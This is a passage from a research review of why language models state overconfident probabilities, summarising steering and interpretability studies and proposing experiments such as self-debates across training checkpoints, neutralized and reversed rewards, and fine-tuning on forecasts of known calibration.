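new output = output − α × v

They did this for every question, whether or not the model had answered it correctly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020 with α = 0.6.

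But such a low ECE doesn't show that the model's probabilities now distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that always gives its average accuracy a as its probability has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of a(1 − a), or 0.16 if a is 20%. Llama's Brier score at the best ECE was 0.161, which is what we would expect if it got about a fifth of the questions right and gave a probability of roughly 20% every time.

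Two other results make this more likely. The experimenters replaced the output of the ten parts with the same fixed average on every question, which removes any information those parts carry about the particular question. This also gave a Brier score of 0.161. With a gentler α of 0.5, the ECE was worse (0.063) but the Brier score was better (0.146). The stronger adjustment that brought average confidence into line with accuracy therefore seems to have reduced discrimination somewhat.

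For Qwen, the steered scores can be compared with those of a model that always states its average accuracy.

| Question set | Accuracy (%) | ECE before steering | Best ECE after | Brier score before | Best Brier score after | Brier score if always stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 17 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| NQOpen | 21 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
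| MMLU | 62.5 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

Steering does slightly better than the constant on the two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen, and worse on the exam questions. On PopQA and NQOpen, the steered numbers contain some information about which answers are right, but the original numbers may have contained as much. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would have shown whether they did.

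Since the models got only about a fifth of the factual questions right, lowering their confidence would have improved calibration regardless of why it was too high. Platt scaling, a standard correction that only remaps the stated numbers using an answer key, brought Llama's ECE on PopQA down to 0.008. The steering results are good evidence that the ten parts affect the stated confidence, but they don't show whether those parts developed during text prediction or during training with a reward.

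### Certain in numbers, uncertain in words

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) compared several ways for the same model to express doubt. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles. In one example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not in the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue box. It might be, but the story doesn't give enough information to know.

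In 300 such puzzles, when the model completed a sentence about the object, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases by using "is" rather than "might be". When it could answer "I don't know", it wrongly gave a definite answer in 27% of cases. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of cases.

The comparison isn't quite fair. The 14% leaves out 61 replies that listed the possibilities or repeated the story. More importantly, the model gave its number without first answering the question. A 5 could mean it was certain the pencil was in the blue box, or certain that the story didn't settle the matter, which would be correct.

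Mazzaccara and colleagues also searched the network for features, which are patterns of activity that tend to represent one idea. They found a small group that was active when the model expressed doubt. Suppressing 20 of these features on puzzles where the model had correctly said "might" reduced its success from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty had no effect. The model therefore seems to express certainty unless something overrides it.

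Tripling the activity of the doubt features corrected 32 of 34 errors in words and 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have said "I don't know". It corrected only 1 of 241 errors in numbers, where the model had given the 5 an average probability of 95%, so even a strong signal of doubt barely changed the result. The test covered one small model with reasoning turned off, and larger or reasoning models may do better.

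### A default number

These results suggest a third possible cause of overconfidence. When someone asks for a number, the model may give a high one by default, without using the information it has about the answer.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 in its answers to a set of difficult exam questions. The model wrote 100 more than 98% of the time, although it got fewer than half of the questions right. When it chose from ten labeled levels instead, its ratings varied and helped to predict what it did next. The model evidently had some information about its own answers that its numerical ratings didn't reflect.

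In most models, the default is probably only part of the number:

stated confidence = (1 − w) × default + w × the model's own estimate of its chance

Suppose the default is 95%, w is 0.27 and the model's own estimates are accurate. It will state about 91% on questions where its chance of being correct is 80%, and about 80% on questions where its chance is 40%. Its overconfidence grows from 11 to 40 points even though its own estimates fully reflect the added difficulty. The value 0.27 matches how weakly the chat models' confidence responded to difficulty on the life-expectancy test. For the reasoning models, w would be about 0.83.

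A fixed number can't have dominated the forecasts on the terminal tasks, because models lowered them almost as much as their success fell. Stated confidence can also reflect how willing a model is to give its answer, even when it poorly predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran had four models without reasoning state their confidence, then later choose between showing their answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Confidence on the ten-level scale predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the difference was mostly close to zero.

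A default number explains how a model produces its estimate. The model could have learned that default by copying people who write "95% sure", or because a reward model gave low numbers worse scores. A default does count against the idea that models have copied people's misjudgments, because a model that uses one can be overconfident without misjudging anything.

The difference between words and numbers is also weak evidence against the reward-bias explanation. Preference data contain many hedges and few confidence scores, so raters' dislike of doubt should affect the model's words most directly. In Qwen3-4B, however, the words were much less overconfident than the numbers.

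## Test designs that would separate the causes

To separate the causes of overconfidence, a researcher needs cases where the causes would produce different results. The table shows what we should see if each cause acted alone. "Guessing" means that training rewarded only correct answers, so the model never learned to hold back. "Playing an advocate" means that the model stays in the role of a debater when it states its confidence.

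| Only cause | Base model | Tuned model | Own answer against another's | Easy against hard questions | Chance of losing instead of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward bias | No gap | Gap appears with preference training | Own higher, if the reward favored self-assurance | High confidence on both | High if the reward favored high numbers, low if it favored self-assurance |
| Imitation | Gap already there | Similar gap, unless tuning changes the voice | Own higher, as in people's writing | Too high on hard, perhaps too low on easy | Low |
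| Guessing | No gap | Gap appears with training on checkable problems | No difference | Gap mostly on hard questions | Low |
| Ownership bias | No gap without an assistant's turn | Gap in the chat format | Own higher | Similar boost on both | Low |
| Default high number | Gap only if the default comes from the training text | Gap | No difference | Same number on both | High |
| Playing an advocate | Gap if the model keeps to the role | Gap in debates only | Assigned side higher, whoever wrote its speeches | Similar boost on both | Low |

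The difficulty column is the least useful, because most of the causes could produce a larger gap on hard questions. The base-model column and the last column distinguish the causes better.

Several causes can also operate together. Reward bias, imitation and guessing would explain how a model learned to be overconfident, while ownership bias, a default number and advocacy would explain how a trained model arrives at the number it states.

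The six designs below are proposals. Published experiments cover parts of most of them, but no published study seems to have run any of them in full.

### Self-debates at every checkpoint

Self-debates need no answer key, so they can show at which stage of training overconfidence appears. The experiment needs a model with a published checkpoint (a saved version) from each stage. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* used several such models, including the Tulu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has public checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify. DPO could pass on a preference for confident answers, while the verified rewards don't favor confidence but may encourage guessing.

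The final model should write all the debates, perhaps one on each of 100 motions, so that the quality of the speeches doesn't change between checkpoints. Every checkpoint then reads the same transcripts and states a probability. The prompt independently varies whether the model has a side to argue for and whether that side's speeches are presented as its own. A copy with no side and no speeches of its own is the neutral judge that Prasad and Nguyen didn't include. It should estimate the proposition's chance of winning in one session and the opposition's in another. Its estimates should then also average 50%, even if one side has the stronger case.

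If the base model already bets 75% and the later checkpoints do the same, neither reward bias nor guessing can explain the excess. If the base model bets 50% and the bets jump after DPO, that would be evidence against imitation of the pretraining text as the cause. A jump at the last stage would suggest that the reward for correct answers is the cause. If the neutral judge also gives each side 75%, advocacy and ownership bias aren't needed to explain the excess.

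The biggest risk is that a base model won't understand the request. A model that writes random numbers between 0 and 100 will average 50%, so it will look perfectly calibrated in a self-debate. To catch this, some transcripts should be extremely one-sided, for example with one debater's speeches replaced by a recipe. If a checkpoint's estimates don't change on those transcripts, its estimates on the others are uninformative. Base models will also need worked examples in the prompt. Every checkpoint should get the same examples, with probabilities that vary widely and average 50%.

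*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the same Tulu model from its base version through three later stages, but it counts confident factual errors and has no debates. The final checkpoint made 852 such errors, a rate of 3.83%. This is 13.7 times the base model's rate (about 0.3%) and 37% above the rate after DPO (about 2.8%), so most of the increase came before the last stage. The paper calls this sequence a causal ladder, but each stage changes the training data as well as the method. The paper also measures confidence using token probabilities, so we still don't know how the model's stated confidence changed.

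Self-debates would be a cheap way to find out. Prasad and Nguyen spent $13 on theirs.

### Splitting a gap among the stages

A researcher with bets from every checkpoint will want to know how much each stage contributed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the final model bets 75% against itself, a gap of 25 points.

| Training (invented numbers) | Average bet (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
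| Base model | 60 | 10 |
| Base model and fine-tuning | 65 | 15 |
| Base model and reward training | 62 | 12 |
| Base model, fine-tuning and reward training | 75 | 25 |

Developers usually publish the models in the first, second and last rows. If we compare only those three, 10 points appear to come from the base model, 5 from fine-tuning and 10 from the reward.

The third row spoils this. Reward training adds only 2 points if the model hasn't been fine-tuned, and fine-tuning adds 13 points if reward training has come first. The contributions depend on the order in which we count them, because some of the gap needs both stages:

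interaction = 25 − 15 − 12 + 10 = 8 points

So the base model accounts for 10 points, fine-tuning alone for 5, reward training alone for 2, and the interaction between the two kinds of training for 8. We could divide those 8 points equally, giving fine-tuning a total of 9 and reward training 6, but the equal split is a convention rather than a fact about the model.

An interaction like this is quite likely, because a base model may seldom write a confidence score when asked, and reward training then has few scores to reinforce until fine-tuning has taught the format. The interaction can also be negative. If fine-tuning has already raised the model's confidence to 95%, reward training can add at most 5 percentage points, however biased the reward is.

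There is some evidence that the stages interact. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better on models they had first fine-tuned on varied confidence targets. During reinforcement learning, these models tried about twice as many different confidence values per question as models without the fine-tuning.

Measuring an interaction requires training the model in the third row. Li and colleagues offer a good template. They trained the same starting model separately with each method on the same problems, so differences in the problems can't explain their results. Self-debates also have an advantage over quizzes, where training can shrink the gap just by raising accuracy.

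### Asking for the chance of losing

A model that states a 75% chance of winning may overestimate its ability, or it may tend to give high numbers whatever the question. Asking for its chance of *losing* separates these causes, because overestimating its ability would lower that answer and a bias toward high numbers would raise it.

Let W and L be the average stated chances of winning and losing in self-debates. Suppose that a model overrates its own chances by b points and adds h points to any probability it states. Then

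W = 50 + b + h

L = 50 − b + h

and we can solve for both:

b = (W − L) / 2 and h = (W + L − 100) / 2

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of winning, and its stated chance is too high by b points from overestimating itself and h points from a tendency to state high numbers. If it states 75% for winning and 25% for losing, b is 25 and h is 0. If it states 75% for both, b is 0 and h is 25. If it states 75% for winning and 55% for losing, b is 10 and h is 15. The two questions need separate sessions, since a model that can see its first answer will probably just subtract it from 100.

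A large b would count against a default high number as the main cause. A large h would count against ownership bias, advocacy, and the idea that models copy people's confidence in themselves. Either result would be consistent with reward bias, but would show whether the reward had taught the model to give high numbers or to favor its own answers.

Suggestibility could look like a bias toward high numbers. If being asked about losing makes the model rate losing as more likely, both L and h rise. A reversed scale can distinguish the two causes. The researcher asks about winning, but on a scale where 0 means certain to win and 100 means certain to lose. A bias toward high numbers would then make the model appear less sure of winning, while suggestibility would still make it appear more sure.

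Meyer and colleagues ran a small version of this test with trivia answers. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for the probability that a fixed answer was *incorrect*, then subtracted it from 1. The result differed from the original estimate by an average of 4.3 points for DeepSeek and 6.6 for Sonnet. By the formula above, h can average at most about 2 points for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet, so neither model had a strong bias toward high numbers. But DeepSeek was underconfident on these questions, so there was no overconfidence for such a bias to explain.

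*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) uses a similar check on claims and their negations. It averages five replies for each claim, which removes some of the noise, but it treats totals above and below 1 as the same failure. The design described here has to record them separately, because only totals above 1 suggest a bias toward high numbers.

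Changing the scale is another way to look for a default. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that on the usual 0–100 scale GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68%. Gemini was right on 79% of the questions where it wrote 100. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' answers crowded closer to the top instead of spreading over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the answers fell clearly outside it. So the default seems to be partly a position near the top of the scale and partly a set of familiar numbers.

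Dai and Wang also reversed the labels at the ends of the scale for GPT-5.2. They measured how much of the information available in the model's answers was reflected in its confidence, where 1 means all of it. The figure fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, so the model evidently followed the reversed labels most of the time. But this design requires knowing whether the model's average confidence dropped, which they don't report.

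### One starting point and three rewards

Retraining can show what a biased reward does to confidence, provided that the comparison includes a neutral reward. Let R(x, y, s) be the reward model's score for an answer y to a prompt x with a stated confidence s, and let R(x, y) be its score for the same answer with the confidence removed. Three copies of one fine-tuned model then train on these rewards:

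| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Original | R(x, y, s) |
| Neutralized | R(x, y) |
| Reversed | 2 × R(x, y) − R(x, y, s) |

For example, if the reward model scores an answer 1.5 without a confidence score and 2.1 with "9 out of 10", the original reward is 2.1, the neutralized reward is 1.5 and the reversed reward is 0.9. The neutralized version removes whatever bonus the reward model gives to a confidence score, and the reversed version turns it into an equal penalty. The three versions differ only in how they treat this bonus. All three copies should get the same prompts, all asking for a confidence score, and the same number of training steps.

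If the reward-bias explanation is right, confidence should rise under the original reward, stay about the same under the neutralized one and fall under the reversed one. If it rises equally under all three, something in reinforcement learning other than the bias is raising it. None of these results would refute the imitation explanation, because it concerns the confidence a model has before this training.

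If the starting model already averages 94% confidence, its confidence can fall much further than it can rise, so the reversed reward would seem far more powerful than the original. A model whose stated confidence varies widely around 60% or 70% would make the comparison fairer, though few fine-tuned models are like that without special training. The researcher should also compare all three copies partway through training, because with enough steps the original reward will push every number to 10 and the reversed reward will push every number to 0, whatever the size of the bias.

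Reading token probabilities instead of stated confidence could produce a false result. *Confident in a Confidence Score* finds that fine-tuning raises the average token probability of most outputs whether or not they get better. This would look like growing confidence in a before-and-after comparison, but mostly not in a comparison with the neutralized copy. Badly formatted answers can also distort results, and Tan and colleagues blame them for a case in which their rewards didn't produce the predicted order of overconfidence.

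Those rewards did not use a reward model. Leng and colleagues used a biased reward model, but neither of their corrected rewards is neutral. The version with three rewards hasn't been published.

### Forecasts of known calibration as training text

The most direct test of imitation is to control what the model imitates. Forecasting websites hold many human forecasts of events whose outcomes we now know, so a researcher can select well-calibrated and overconfident forecasts on the same questions and fine-tune a separate copy of a base model on each set. Both copies then state their confidence in their own answers to trivia questions that weren't in the training text.

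Real overconfident forecasters may also know less or write differently than calibrated ones, so it is cleaner to make overconfident forecasts by stretching calibrated ones away from 50%, for example by multiplying their log-odds by 1.5. This turns 70% into 78% and 90% into 96% without changing the order of the forecasts.

Training two more copies would show what the model imitates. The first trains on the stretched forecasts, shuffled among the questions. If it becomes as overconfident as the copy trained on unshuffled forecasts, models learn how often people write each number rather than when people are sure. The second trains on calibrated forecasts, but only those of at least 90% or at most 10%, to imitate people who post only when they are sure. If this copy becomes overconfident about everything else, then selection alone can make a model overconfident even when its training text is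 well calibrated.

If the copies don't differ on trivia, that would be evidence against imitation, but not conclusive evidence, because a few thousand examples may be too few to change what a model learned from trillions of words. If the copy trained on stretched forecasts becomes more overconfident, that would show that imitation can cause overconfidence. Whether it did so in existing models would still depend on how overconfident their training text was.

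The way researchers select the forecasts can create overconfidence by accident. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) describes this problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on its own forecasts, and kept only those with a better Brier score than the human crowd's. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the crowd says 70%, and the model says 80% half the time and 60% otherwise. If the event happens, only the 80% forecasts beat the crowd, and if it doesn't, only the 60% forecasts do. The average forecast that survives is

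0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74%

which is four points too high, although the model's own forecasts averaged 70%. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaging the rest with the crowd's. In this example, averaging would bring the target down to 72%.

A control model trained with randomized labels is also worth including, as in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025). That paper fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which improved its Brier score from 0.211 to 0.197. The control scored 0.212, so the gain didn't come merely from seeing more forecasting text.

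Several published methods train on confidence targets or human forecasts, but not to make a model overconfident, which is what this design requires. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses human forecasts to train a separate program that corrects the model's forecasts. The program gets better at separating events that happen from events that don't, but the model itself isn't trained on the human forecasts. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) changes the confidence the model states, using targets based on how often its repeated answers agree. If answers that agree 8 times out of 10 are right only 35% of the time, the target is about 35%. The researchers add a little random noise to each target to keep the model from memorizing a few values, which would be sensible here too.

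### Answering as someone else

Researchers can also test for imitation without training a model. They ask a model to state its confidence as people with known calibration would, such as weather forecasters, who are often well calibrated, or college debaters, who overrate their chances. The answer to each question is fixed in the prompt, so only the confidence can change.

A model that has learned how different groups of people express confidence should reproduce the differences between them, including their size, when it plays a member of each group. If its confidence is the same in every role, this would be evidence against imitation of particular voices. The most important comparison is between the human groups' confidence and the model's confidence when it has no role. If the model's confidence closely matches one group's on both easy and hard questions, the model may have adopted that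 group's voice. If the model's confidence is far above every group's, explaining it would require another cause besides imitation, such as selection or reward.

This design also works for base models, because the researcher can place the question inside a weather bulletin or a debater's diary instead of giving an instruction.

Published experiments with roles have had mixed results. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues told models that they were "confident" or "cautious", which hardly changed the models' stated confidence. Xu and colleagues found clear differences between expert and layman roles. All three models in their study were more overconfident as an expert than in their usual assistant voice, and less overconfident as a layman. This is some evidence against the suggestion that post-training simply makes a model talk like an expert.

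A prompt that describes good forecasting is a poor test because it also tells the model what to do. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model it is a forecaster with a strong record and that forecasters should match their probabilities to actual frequencies. If this prompt improved calibration, the improvement could come from the instruction rather than the role. In Dai and Wang's experiment, a calibrated-forecaster role barely changed how well GPT-5.2's confidence tracked its mistakes (0.93 instead of 0.94), but again they don't report the average confidence.

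The researcher could invent a group and state its record, for example a panel whose 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time, so that the test doesn't rely on what the model already believes about weather forecasters. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) used this approach for economic choices in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people preferred one of two imaginary currencies of equal value. The models then preferred it too, though less strongly when that choice cost them more. In another experiment, the models read research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models showed more loss aversion in their own choices when the research reported more of it in people.

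A version for confidence would give the model a report that people were overconfident by 20 points on some quiz, or underconfident by 10, and then ask how sure it is of its own answers. The prompt shouldn't tell the model to rely on the report. Yechiam and Tarabeih told their models to use only the information provided, so the models may have copied partly because they were following instructions. Even without that instruction, the experiment could show only that models copy what they read in a prompt. The fine-tuning design is a better test of whether they copied overconfidence from training text.

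### Reward models with more and less bias

If biased reward models cause overconfidence, more biased ones should cause more of it. A researcher could test this by measuring the bias of many reward models, training the same starting model with each, and checking whether the trained models' confidence rises with the bias.

The bias has to be on a common scale, since one reward model's scores may range from −2 to 2 and another's from −20 to 20. A reasonable measure is

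bias = (average score with high confidence − average score with low confidence) / standard deviation of the scores of ordinary answers

where the same answers, all of them false, appear with high and low confidence.

If overconfidence didn't rise with the bias, that would count against the reward-bias explanation, as long as the models wrote varied confidence scores during training. A clear rise would support it, but reward models differ in many other ways. Fein and colleagues measured biases in five reward models and tested whether four of them give higher scores to text in the style of particular language models. A reward model that gives higher scores to the style of a very confident chatbot could make a language model overconfident without rewarding confidence itself.

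Five reward models are also too few. With five points, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With twenty it has to exceed 0.44, but then the researcher has to train twenty language models. A cheaper version makes the series from a single reward model:

reward = R(x, y) + k × ( R(x, y, s) − R(x, y) )

The reward is the original when k = 1, neutralized when k = 0 and reversed when k = −1. Values such as 0.5 and 2 would show whether the effect is proportional to the bias. Varying k removes the other differences between reward models, but it can't show whether differences in bias among real reward models explain why some chatbots are more overconfident than others. No one seems to have published either version.

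### How many bets are enough

The individual bets in the plain self-debates had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Suppose that a researcher wants to detect a difference of 5 points between two conditions, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If σ is the standard deviation and δ the difference, each condition needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 25 ≈ 141 bets

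Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take four times as many bets as detecting one of 5 points. Testing for an interaction between two stages requires comparing four conditions instead of two, so detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 282 bets per condition.

The formula assumes that the bets are independent, which they aren't if they share a model or a motion. In Prasad and Nguyen's plain self-debates, each of the ten models made 12 opening bets, and the models' averages ranged from 43% to 77%. From the averages and standard deviations they report, about 36% of the variance lies between models. The usual correction multiplies the required number by

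1 + (12 − 1) × 0.36 ≈ 5

If the two conditions used different models, each would need about 700 bets, from almost 60 models. Using the same models in both is much better because the differences between models then cancel. The remaining standard deviation is about 12 points, so around 100 bets per condition would be enough if the change affects every model alike. Using the same motions in both conditions helps for the same reason. A hundred motions with one debate each give more information than six motions with 17 debates each, and rerunning the same debate at a temperature of zero adds none.

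In the designs that involve training, more bets can't make up for too few training runs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed may end with different levels of confidence, and a thousand bets from each would only measure that accident precisely. If such runs varied with a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure), detecting a 5-point effect would take

2 × 7.84 × 16 / 25 ≈ 10 runs per condition

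With three rewards, that makes 30 training runs, so researchers will probably have to do these experiments on small models first.
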